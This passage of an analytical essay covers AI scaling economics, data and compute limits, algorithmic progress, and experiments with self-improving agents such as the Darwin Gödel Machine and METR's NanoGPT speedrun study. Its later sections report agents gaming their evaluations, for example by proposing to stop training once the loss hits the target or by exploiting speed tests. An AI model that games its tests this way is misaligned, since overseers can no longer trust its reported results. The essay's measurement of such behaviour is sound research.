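Language models suited investors because scaling laws let a laboratory estimate what its money would buy. *The Scaling Hypothesis* notes that, because of its earlier scaling research, OpenAI needed only one full-size training run for GPT-3 and didn't pay for failed attempts. Sutskever told Patel that companies love scaling because it is "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". Research is harder to fund because a manager can only tell researchers to come up with something.

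The forecast covered only the loss, not what customers would pay for. But one model could serve thousands of uses, which spread the risk that any one of them wouldn't sell. The model was also cheap to run. GPT-3 could write a hundred pages on about 0.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, worth a few cents. OpenAI could therefore sell access to each model while it prepared the next. Sales paid for part of a larger model, and the attention attracted investors, who supplied the rest.

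A project's present value depends heavily on how soon it has something to sell. Suppose two projects each cost $100 million, and the backer of each collects 10 percent of the benefits and requires a return of 15 percent a year. The first has a 50 percent chance of producing a useful product in 3 years, and it breaks even if the benefits are worth about $3 billion. The second is an attempt at general AI with a 5 percent chance of paying off in 20 years. To break even, it needs benefits of about $330 billion, more than a hundred times as much.

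Unlike language models, open-ended search had no fitted law that backers could use to predict how much more interesting its inventions would become with ten times the compute. A search could also stop producing new things, as AdA's nearly did after a month. These searches typically produced agents for simulated worlds, and such agents had no obvious customers.

Even the search for better network designs, the part of Clune's program closest to ordinary engineering, lost out to scaling. Gwern had once been very interested in automated design search as a way to turn compute into progress without human experts, but by 2022 considered it a waste of compute because enlarging a standard model had helped more. A laboratory that wanted better results quickly had good reason to enlarge standard models too, though this is little evidence about the value of a search that could find an entirely new way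 of learning.

Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, offers another explanation. She argues that there are many ways to build AI, and that it is no accident the industry settled on the most expensive one while companies with cloud businesses dominated the leading laboratories. Those companies can bear costs that smaller competitors can't. Her argument helps explain Microsoft's investment and the spending after 2022. It is less convincing about how the approach began, since Google had an enormous computing business and let a small nonprofit pursue it first.

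### Did language models starve other research?

Some prominent researchers complain that language models took money and people away from more basic work. Richard Sutton helped found a DeepMind office in Edmonton, Canada, in 2017. Google closed it in 2023, and Sutton left the company. The Logic reports that Google's growing focus on language models seems to have been part of the reason, and that Sutton worried they were drawing attention away from theoretical questions. Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023) reports that he planned a nonprofit institute to continue the office's work on agents that pursue their own goals. The Decoder quotes him as writing that AI, now a huge industry, has to an extent "lost its way".

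François Chollet, who created a well-known test of how efficiently AI systems learn new tasks, has made a similar complaint. He says that around 2015 far fewer people worked on AI, but progress was faster because they explored more directions, whereas now almost everyone works on some version of the same thing. Sutskever agrees that people are working on similar things, and told Patel that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" and left the field with more companies than ideas.

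All three have reasons to favor other approaches, and Sutskever runs a company, Safe Superintelligence, that appeals to investors because it does something different. Their complaint also combines the claim that other research got a smaller share of the money with the claim that it got less money. Language models clearly took a larger share, but total spending grew so much that other research could have gained as well. If basic research fell from half of all spending to a twentieth while spending grew twentyfold, its budget would have doubled. The leading companies don't publish figures that would show whether funding for other research rose or fell.

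The evidence that companies redirected particular projects is clearer. As well as giving up the Edmonton office, Google stopped work on Gato, a single DeepMind network that could play games, hold conversations and control a robot arm. Gwern attributes this to the order to concentrate on Gemini.

The loss of people and attention may have mattered more than the loss of money, because testing a new idea can take little computing power. Sutskever points out that the experiments behind the Transformer each used no more than 64 chips from 2017, equivalent to about two of today's. By 2025 there was money for unconventional research, at least for famous researchers. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion without a product, and when Patel asked how it would make money, Sutskever said the answer would "reveal itself". Less well-known researchers could hardly have raised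 money on those terms.

A good reply to the complaint is that language models turned out to be the tool self-improving AI needed. EURISKO's attempts to improve itself failed largely because small changes to long code nearly always broke it. A language model trained on a lot of human code can propose a change that has some purpose and is likely to run, and the system can then test it. In 2022, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* suggested that GPT-3 could generate hard problems, pick its best answers by majority vote and train on them.

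In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls language models both a positive and a negative example of his "bitter lesson". They made it possible to use far more computation, but they depend on human text, which he thinks will eventually hold them back. If he is right, the money spent on them paid for a very useful tool but also delayed work on methods that could go further. The usefulness of language models doesn't rule out such a delay, because nobody spent comparable sums on the alternatives.

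## 2022 to 2026: how far scaling can carry learning

We can put rough numbers on Sutton's worry that human text will eventually hold language models back. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human text worth training on, and expected models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Patel, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, so the largest training sets may already be close to the limit.

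### Running out of text

Under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly fifty times the compute used to train Grok 4. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, one would reach that size around the start of 2028. In practice, developers use up text sooner because they train smaller models, which cost less to run, on far more tokens than the rule recommends.

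Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, limited data would then add only 0.011 nats to the loss, compared with 0.075 for Chinchilla itself. If the formula holds at that scale, more text of the same kind would hardly lower the average loss. The larger problem is that people rarely wrote down the hours of false starts that produced the many finished programs and financial models on the internet.

Developers can stretch the supply of training text by repeating it. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text. After that, each pass adds less, until further training on the same text adds nothing.

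Developers can also train models on synthetic data, meaning text that models write. A small model can learn a great deal from a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with about 3 percent of its training compute. This helps developers with weaker models catch up, but the best model has no stronger model to learn from. For that model, developers generate many solutions to problems with checkable answers and keep the ones that pass, much as STaR does. This works well in mathematics and coding. In other fields, companies mostly pay experts for demonstrations. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the news site Transformer, puts these companies' spending on outside data at billions of dollars a year.

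### Better algorithms or better data

Better methods reduce the need for both compute and data, but their rate of improvement is hard to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, describes two approaches. One is to choose a level of ability, find the least training compute any model used to reach it each year, and measure how fast that amount falls. There are so few suitable models that some of these estimates imply a 30,000-fold gain in efficiency each year. The other is to fit a formula that relates ability to compute and date across many models.

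Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used the second approach in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They found that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or nearly threefold a year. Their formula assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any date. The economist Parker Whitfill has pointed out that this assumption is false and that true progress could be up to nine times slower.

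Most later estimates are similar or higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite 3.5 times a year for all stages of training combined. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year. After removing the effects of cheaper chips and competition, it attributes a fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure for the yearly fall in compute needed to match an existing ability, though that figure depends on subjective weights. Ho's best guess is now tenfold a year for all of training, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

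Ho himself finds that guess a little odd. GPT-2 came out almost six years before DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient, but the two models' designs are not nearly that different. Much of the improvement may instead come from better data, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*.

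Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, tested this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026). They took one published model recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the oldest data to the newest helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Multiplied together, these gains come to 44-fold, but the newest recipe and newest data combined gave only about a 15-fold gain, or 1.57-fold a year.

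Filtering probably matters more for small models, which have little capacity to spare for low-quality text. The newer recipes also made much larger training runs possible, a benefit the experiment could not detect. Most of the collections were selected from the same scrape of the web, which limits how much better selection can get.

### Gains that depend on scale

The other explanation for fast measured progress is that some inventions improve efficiency more when a developer has more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) first removed recent improvements from a small Transformer to see how much more compute it needed without them. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together with the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, the standard language network before 2017, they reduced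 it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7.

Next they trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and compared the slopes of their scaling laws. Hestness and colleagues had found that a network's design hardly changes the slope, but here the Transformer's slope was steeper than the LSTM's. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

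A small difference in slope is enough to do this. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.10) for a new design and C^(−0.08) for an old one, and the two are equal at some small amount of compute C₀. To match the new design at compute C, the old one needs

C × (C/C₀)^0.25

The advantage is therefore (C/C₀)^0.25, which grows tenfold whenever compute grows 10,000-fold, even if nobody invents anything.

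Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to the Transformer had the same effect as multiplying compute by 352. Chinchilla's better balance of model size and training data added a factor of 3.7, and all other improvements added a factor of 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and Chinchilla changes, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88 percent of that gain. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same eleven years might be only twentyfold.

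So if the supply of chips stops growing, developers would keep the advantage the Transformer already gives them, but it would stop increasing, and further gains would have to come from new inventions. An invention as good as the Transformer could still help a lot at today's scale, but it might be hard to recognize, because a design that is better on a huge computer can look ordinary, or even worse, in a small test. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stood still.

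The evidence for this is thin. The models had at most 29 million parameters, and the LSTM results are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude that nobody tested. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs. Ho adds that models improved greatly in the past year without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

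Since late 2024, many of the gains have come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and from letting models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Both methods use compute, but neither follows the Chinchilla law.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to a model's pass rate R:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

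R₀ is the pass rate before this training, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. If B is 1, a model that starts at 20 percent with a ceiling of 60 percent reaches 40 percent at compute M, 56 percent at ten times M, and just under 60 percent at a hundred times M, so the last tenfold increase in compute adds about 3 points.

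In reinforcement learning runs totaling more than 400,000 hours of GPU time, some design choices raised the highest performance a model could reach, while others only got it there faster. Performance early in a run predicted later performance well, so reinforcement learning is becoming as easy to plan as pretraining. But each performance curve applies to only one set of problems. To keep improving a model, a developer needs a steady supply of harder problems and programs that can check the answers.

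In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord used OpenAI's published charts to compare reinforcement learning with longer reasoning at the time of use. He found that a hundredfold increase in reasoning typically gives the same gain as a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. Developers could make such large increases in reinforcement learning at first because they started from very little. If reinforcement learning was 1 percent of a model's training compute, a 10,000-fold increase takes a hundred times as much compute as the whole original run. Ord concludes that most further gains will have to come from longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of each use.

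Part of the problem is that a model learns little from each attempt. In pretraining it gets a correction on every token, whereas a pass-or-fail grade gives it at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates less than one bit per 10,000 tokens for long chains of reasoning, and developers are now training on tasks that take far longer. However, one bit about whether a day's work succeeded may be more useful than many bits about which word comes next.

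Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord had few data points and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since those charts. The cost of reaching a given ability also falls quickly. At the five- to tenfold yearly declines in *The Price of Progress*, a task that needs a hundred times as much reasoning as an ordinary one would, in two to three years, cost what the ordinary one costs today. This is a good answer to Ord for any fixed ability, but a weaker one for the newest abilities, which are always expensive when they first appear. In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord forecast an appreciable slowdown from 2027 onward, so his forecast remains untested.

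### Chips, power and money

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the computing power used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year while the world's total grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of the total doubles every year. Starting from 1 percent, the largest run would need all of the world's AI computing power in less than seven years.

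Companies have kept increasing their computing power faster than the chip supply grows, partly by taking a larger share of the chips. Dylan Patel, founder of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in August that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 is for OpenAI and Anthropic, so their share can at most triple. Power is also becoming a problem. In Epoch's September ranking, the largest operating AI data center, Colossus 2, had about 946 megawatts of power for its computers, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor.

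Money sets a similar limit. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. After three more years of fourfold growth, Anthropic's yearly bill would be about $2.5 trillion. Scaling continues, but the recent pace can last only a few more years unless AI revenue grows enormously.

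### How much experience a person needs

These limits would matter little if a system learned as efficiently as a person. Patel estimates that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood. A model trained on 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens sees 50,000 to 500,000 times as much. The comparison is rough. Cotra's figures for GPT-3 imply that a person takes in about 3 billion tokens in a lifetime, but the model would still see more than 3,000 times as much.

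Patel answers several objections to this comparison, including that evolution did the pretraining for us over billions of years. The human genome is too small to contain that much learned knowledge. It holds about 750 million bytes, less than the 3 gigabytes Patel gives it, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. The genome could contain a better way of learning, including rules for what a baby should pay attention to. If so, AI is missing an algorithm, and training on more text is an inefficient substitute for it.

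People also see, hear and touch, which might add tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Patel points out that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else despite getting much less of this input. That is good evidence that no single sense is essential, but it doesn't show that language alone would be enough, because nobody grows up without any senses.

Larger models alone are unlikely to close the gap. By Patel's rough count, leading models have about 5 trillion parameters, while a brain has 100 trillion synapses. But by the Chinchilla formula, even infinite size would reduce the text a model needs by only a factor of about seven.

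The same difference appears outside language. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. Even counting the teenager's 16 years of seeing and moving as practice, Patel finds at least a thousandfold difference.

### Learning that lasts

Language models can learn some tasks quickly from a few examples in the prompt, as GPT-3 showed. But their parameters don't change, so a model loses what it learned when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it as notes for next time. A new employee who forgot everything each evening and relied on a notebook could still be useful, but would be unlikely to become an expert.

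The obvious remedy is continual learning, but adjusting the parameters after release has two known problems. New training can overwrite old knowledge, and networks can lose the ability to learn. Sutton and his colleagues demonstrated the second in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia et al., 2023). They gave a network a long series of picture-sorting tasks, each with two new kinds of object. Its accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent by the 2,000th, about the same as a far simpler method's. Resetting a few little-used units during training prevented most of the decline. The problem can therefore be at least partly solved in small networks by changing the training method rather than adding compute.

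Sara Hooker, a former head of research at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that small new models often beat much larger old ones, which makes size a poor guide to ability. Her observation is correct, but many of those small models learned from the output of large ones, so their success is only partly evidence against scale. Hooker co-founded Adaption Labs to build systems that keep adapting as people use them.

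The founders of other new companies disagree about what is missing. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, also from the site Transformer, describes three of their ideas:

- Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants systems that predict an abstract summary of what happens next instead of every word or pixel. A robot using one such model moved objects on command that it had never seen before.
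- David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, wants AI to learn from its own trial and error without any human data, as AlphaZero did.
- Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind researcher, compares a language model to a net that always has holes, however densely one weaves it. Cao wants to add explicit concepts that the system can revise.

All three are still far from showing human-level learning. Silver's approach would remove the dependence on human text, but such programs have so far needed much more practice than a person. Cao's company reported that its system had proposed an unusual 3D-printed sheet modeled on a butterfly's wing. When the article's writer and editor gave Claude the same problem, it produced something similar.

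Defenders of scaling can accept most of this criticism and still argue that it doesn't matter much. As Patel points out, a company trains a model once and then uses it in billions of conversations, so even very wasteful training can be profitable. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind thinks existing methods might be enough with some innovation, and gives about even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing.

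### Solved problems and a change of mind

In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By late 2026, wasteful training had produced abilities that many skeptics did not expect. An AI system solved the Erdős unit distance problem, a question about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's models then took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are some of the most famous open questions in mathematics.

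These results show that systems with poor sample efficiency can do more than repeat what people already know. They are weaker evidence about human-level learning, because mathematics suits these methods unusually well. A model can make any number of attempts at a proof, and a checker can reject the bad ones. In a conversation recorded in Li and Litt's *Daniel Litt* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt says that models still struggle to build theories and find the right questions.

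Patel had been one of the best-known skeptics. In June 2025 he called continual learning a huge bottleneck. That December, he argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if a human-like learner were really close, it would make no sense for companies to train models in one skill after another. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

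He changed his mind because his view of AI research changed, not because models had begun to learn like people. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he still calls them narrow, and says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". He now thinks that AI research, like mathematics, has many results that a program can check, such as the loss on held-out text, and that developers mostly want a method that works, even if no one understands why. So he expects narrow systems to find the more efficient learning algorithm themselves.

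If that is right, two steps in claim A swap, and AI becomes good at research before it has human-level learning. Its lack of sample efficiency would then be a problem it could research instead of a reason why it can't do research.

Cindy Wu, one of the people Patel answers, objects that somebody has to define the scores, and that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure no system can cheat. Patel suggests measures such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or whether one that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. These are good tests of learning, but they take much longer to run than measuring loss. The second would also need far more text from before 1700 than exists if the learner were as inefficient as today's AIs. The tests would be most useful once a good algorithm was nearly ready.

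### Whether data could slow self-improvement

Even if AI can do research, it may lack the data to keep getting better at it. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes the quantity of data from its quality and its coverage of different skills. It does not expect quantity to be a serious obstacle, because researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

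Improving the quality of training data is harder. Until now, developers have mostly raised it toward the level of the best human experts by filtering text or paying for demonstrations. Beyond that level there are no human examples to copy, so AI has to produce better examples than any it has seen. Longer reasoning and problems with checkable answers make this possible, but they take a lot of compute.

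Coverage gets worse whenever AI invents something. Today's models understand the Transformer from millions of posts, tutorials and programs, and no such material would exist for its replacement. A model that needs many examples could match human researchers on current methods and then fall behind them on its own inventions. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax". It concludes that each step of self-improvement would take longer, but that later steps could still be faster than earlier ones because it assumes the slowdown is about the same each time. That assumption is a guess, and the slowdown would grow if each new method were stranger than the one before.

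Tom Davidson of Forethought expects AI to find a learning algorithm about as efficient as a person's by working on tasks inside a data center, and then to use it everywhere else. Learning methods transfer well between fields, even though skills don't. AlphaZero used the same method to learn chess and Go, and the Transformer, which Google built for translation, also works for images and sound.

Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks even very efficient learning can't replace information that nobody has recorded. Research involves judging which experiments to run and managing enormous computers and chip factories, and much of the knowledge this takes exists only in people's heads. If every worker at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained what they were doing, Reed would expect the process to take several years, including months of recording, a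 failed first attempt and further delays.

Reed's example is more convincing for chip factories than for software research, where AI companies already own the records and can watch the work as it happens. Davidson's case depends on an algorithm that nobody has found. An early sign of such an algorithm would be a model that learned an unfamiliar game in about as many hours of play as a person needs.

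## 2023 to 2026: experiments with systems that improve themselves

Since 2023, researchers have built many working systems that improve themselves in limited ways. Nearly all run the same loop. A language model proposes a change, usually to code. The system tests the changed version, keeps or archives it if the result is good enough, and starts again. EURISKO worked similarly in the early 1980s, but without a language model.

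The systems differ in what they change. Some improve only a product, for example by making an algorithm faster. Others improve the agent that makes the products, and a few also change the procedure that improves the agent.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known of these systems is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one simple agent. It consisted of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Each round then went as follows:

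1. The program picks parents from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. OpenAI's model o1 reads the log of a coding task that a parent failed, and describes one general improvement in the form of a request to a programmer.
3. The parent edits its own code to make the improvement. The edited copy is its child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks and, if it does well enough, a larger set.
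5. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The chance that the program picks a particular agent as a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half its tasks and has four children gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves only 30 percent but has no children gets 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to try the weaker agent. This keeps it from spending all its effort on the current leader.

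After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of a sample of SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agent had learned to view and replace individual lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

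Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part removed. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved, with a smaller Polyglot sample.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

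The fourth version matters most here because its improver stays fixed. It still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so about a third of the full system's gain may have come from agents that had become better at editing agents. However, some of the difference could be due to extra spending. Both versions ran for the same number of rounds, but the full run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the version with a fixed improver cost about $10,000.

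The loop never changed the language model, the benchmark or the rule for picking parents. In the Polyglot run, the agents used OpenAI's small model o3-mini. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the starting agent, it solved 32.0 percent of the tasks, slightly more than the agents reached with o3-mini after all 80 rounds. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the improved agent raised this only to 33.3 percent. The improvements from the SWE-bench run carried over much better, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0 to 59.5 percent.

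### What other systems improve

STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer that Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2023, starts with a short program, the improver, that prompts a language model for better versions of any program it is given. STOP then runs the improver on the improver's own code. It scores the improver directly, by how well it improves a set of other programs, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine uses coding skill as a stand-in for that ability. With GPT-4, STOP produced improvers that used well-known search methods such as genetic algorithms, and the average score on new problems rose. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the score fell. Zelikman's team did not consider this full recursive self-improvement, because the language model stayed the same.

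AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves products. It keeps a population of programs for a given problem, has a language model propose changes, and scores the results automatically. One result fed back into the system itself, though the effect was small. AlphaEvolve found a faster way to do a calculation used in training Gemini, the family of models it runs on, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent.

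Training on self-generated tasks changes the language model's parameters. Liu and colleagues describe two systems that do this. In Absolute Zero, a model invents reasoning problems and runs code to check the answers. In R-Zero, a "Challenger" learns to write problems for a "Solver", and the two take turns training. Like STaR, both depend on reliable checking of the answers. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) mentions a self-play experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while the share of correct answers stayed the same.

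The AI Scientist, by the Tokyo company Sakana AI, comes up with a research idea, runs the experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. In 2025, three papers from its second version went to blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading AI conference. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them scored above the threshold for acceptance. Producing more papers does not make the AI Scientist better at research, because nothing it discovers changes the system itself.

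The simplest loop is Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. An agent edits the training code for a small Transformer, runs it briefly, and keeps the edit if the result improves, but the agent does not change.

| System | What improves | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and working methods | Language model, parent selection, benchmark |
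| STOP | The program that improves other programs | Language model, scoring |
| AlphaEvolve | Algorithms for a given problem | Search procedure, scoring |
| Absolute Zero and R-Zero | The model's parameters and practice problems | Training method |
| The AI Scientist | Ideas and papers | The system that produces them |
| Autoresearch | Training code for a small model | The agent, the measure of success |

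### A research agent rewritten for eight days

The company Weco applied the loop to an agent that does AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets a fixed budget to improve code for tasks such as training a model. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the system keeps the new version if its solutions do better on hidden data.

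In eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The research agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, higher than the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent divides its effort among several strategies instead of always refining the best solution so far. It also reads a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history. This made its prompts about fifty times shorter on two benchmarks and left money for more attempts.

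The number of accepted rewrites proves very little. Suppose none of the 99 rewrites made any difference and every change in the grade was random noise. The second grade would still have a 1 in 2 chance of being the highest so far, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. Chen, Zhu and Zheng use this reasoning to calculate how many worthless changes a loop would accept:

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

Weco's main run accepted seven, and two repeat runs accepted two and four, so the average was about what noise alone would give.

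Much better evidence comes from four benchmarks that had no influence on which rewrites the system kept. The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on all of them, including one task, improving the core of a weather model, that was unlike any used for selection. The gains were therefore real. However, the engineers' agent proposed every rewrite in the main run, so the loop produced a better researcher without changing the agent that made the improvements.

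### Agents and the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. By then, four recent records had been credited to AI agents, according to METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI agents can do.

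In July, METR (2026) used the contest to test a measure called the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress. The agent would make more progress than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

METR first estimated the cost of human progress. Two leading contributors described the time they had put into six of their records, and a language model estimated the effort behind the other records. Both methods suggested that making training 1 percent faster takes very roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

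Six models then worked alone, starting from a March 2026 record training time of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 chips for experiments. METR reran their solutions many times, because training times vary and a lucky run can look like progress. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5 percent faster. GPT-5.5 made it about 1 percent faster and had a horizon of $2,300.

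The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer especially liked a faster way to load data, which GPT-5.5 had found by studying its own training logs. But most of the agents' work was "fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly different settings for the same few options. Human contributors more often changed the network's design or the software around it, and such changes are more likely to help with other models.

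The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. Opus 4.8's horizon is $14,400 if people need $10,000 for a 1 percent gain, but $120 if they need $1,000. The comparison is also unfair to the agents, since experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of their costs, while METR left computing out of the human figure because contributors had spent little on it. It is more certain that the agents' gains were small. People had put an estimated $250,000 worth of labour into the contest, and the best agent added the equivalent of one or two human contributions. However, METR tested agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might do much better than either.

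### Why the gains flatten

METR explains the results with Cunningham and Shetty's "apple-picking model", in which possible improvements are like apples on a tree and the harder ones hang higher. An agent quickly picks the apples within its reach and then gets almost nothing, however long it continues, while people pick more slowly but can reach higher.

The model explains why running an agent ten times doesn't give ten times the gain, even if the agent does better than a person with $1,000. The first run finds the easy improvements, leaving only harder ones for the second. The model predicts that agents will do better than people at small budgets and worse at large ones. It also predicts that an agent will do worse relative to people if other agents have already worked on the problem, but not if people have.

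It also shows what limits the expenditure horizon. If all the improvements within an agent's reach add up to a gain of G percent, and it finds them cheaply, its horizon is about

G × $2,500

A total of 1.3 percent gives about $3,300, the figure for Opus 4.8. Halving the agent's costs would barely change this, but doubling its reach would double the horizon. The fit is only approximate because the newer models still made some progress after spending thousands of dollars, with similar gains each time their spending doubled.

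An agent can find more improvements when it runs on a better language model. In the NanoGPT study, older models found no real gains where newer ones found gains of 1 to 1.5 percent. Most self-improving systems can't make this kind of progress by themselves, because they change only the code around the model. Zhang and colleagues say that the Darwin Gödel Machine could in principle rewrite its own training program, but they left this out because training a new model was too expensive and complicated. A flat curve in one of these experiments is therefore weak evidence about progress at a company where AI helps to build each new model.

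Gains can also flatten, or turn out to be false, because the system learns to pass the test instead of doing the task. In the NanoGPT study, Opus 4.8 proposed stopping training as soon as the loss reached the target, but the maintainer rejected this as too brittle. In a robotics experiment that Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite, changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never succeeded at the task. Sakana AI reports that some changes its systems made to themselves "pass benchmarks but fail in deployment".

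Self-improvement doesn't always make agents more likely to exploit tests. Srikanth and colleagues gave their agents an unfamiliar task, writing faster code for graphics chips, and checked whether the code was still faster inside real training programs. The starting agent exploited the test in 55 percent of cases and the final one in 32 percent, compared with 39 percent for the engineers' agent. Weco had not selected agents for honesty, but it had graded them on data they couldn't see, so chasing misleading scores was less likely to improve their grades.

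### Six days on open research questions

The loops described so far need a score to improve, and much research has none. Kirgis and colleagues therefore gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, another leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when changes in data make a model's predictions from tables unreliable. The agents couldn't find the answers online, and researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results.

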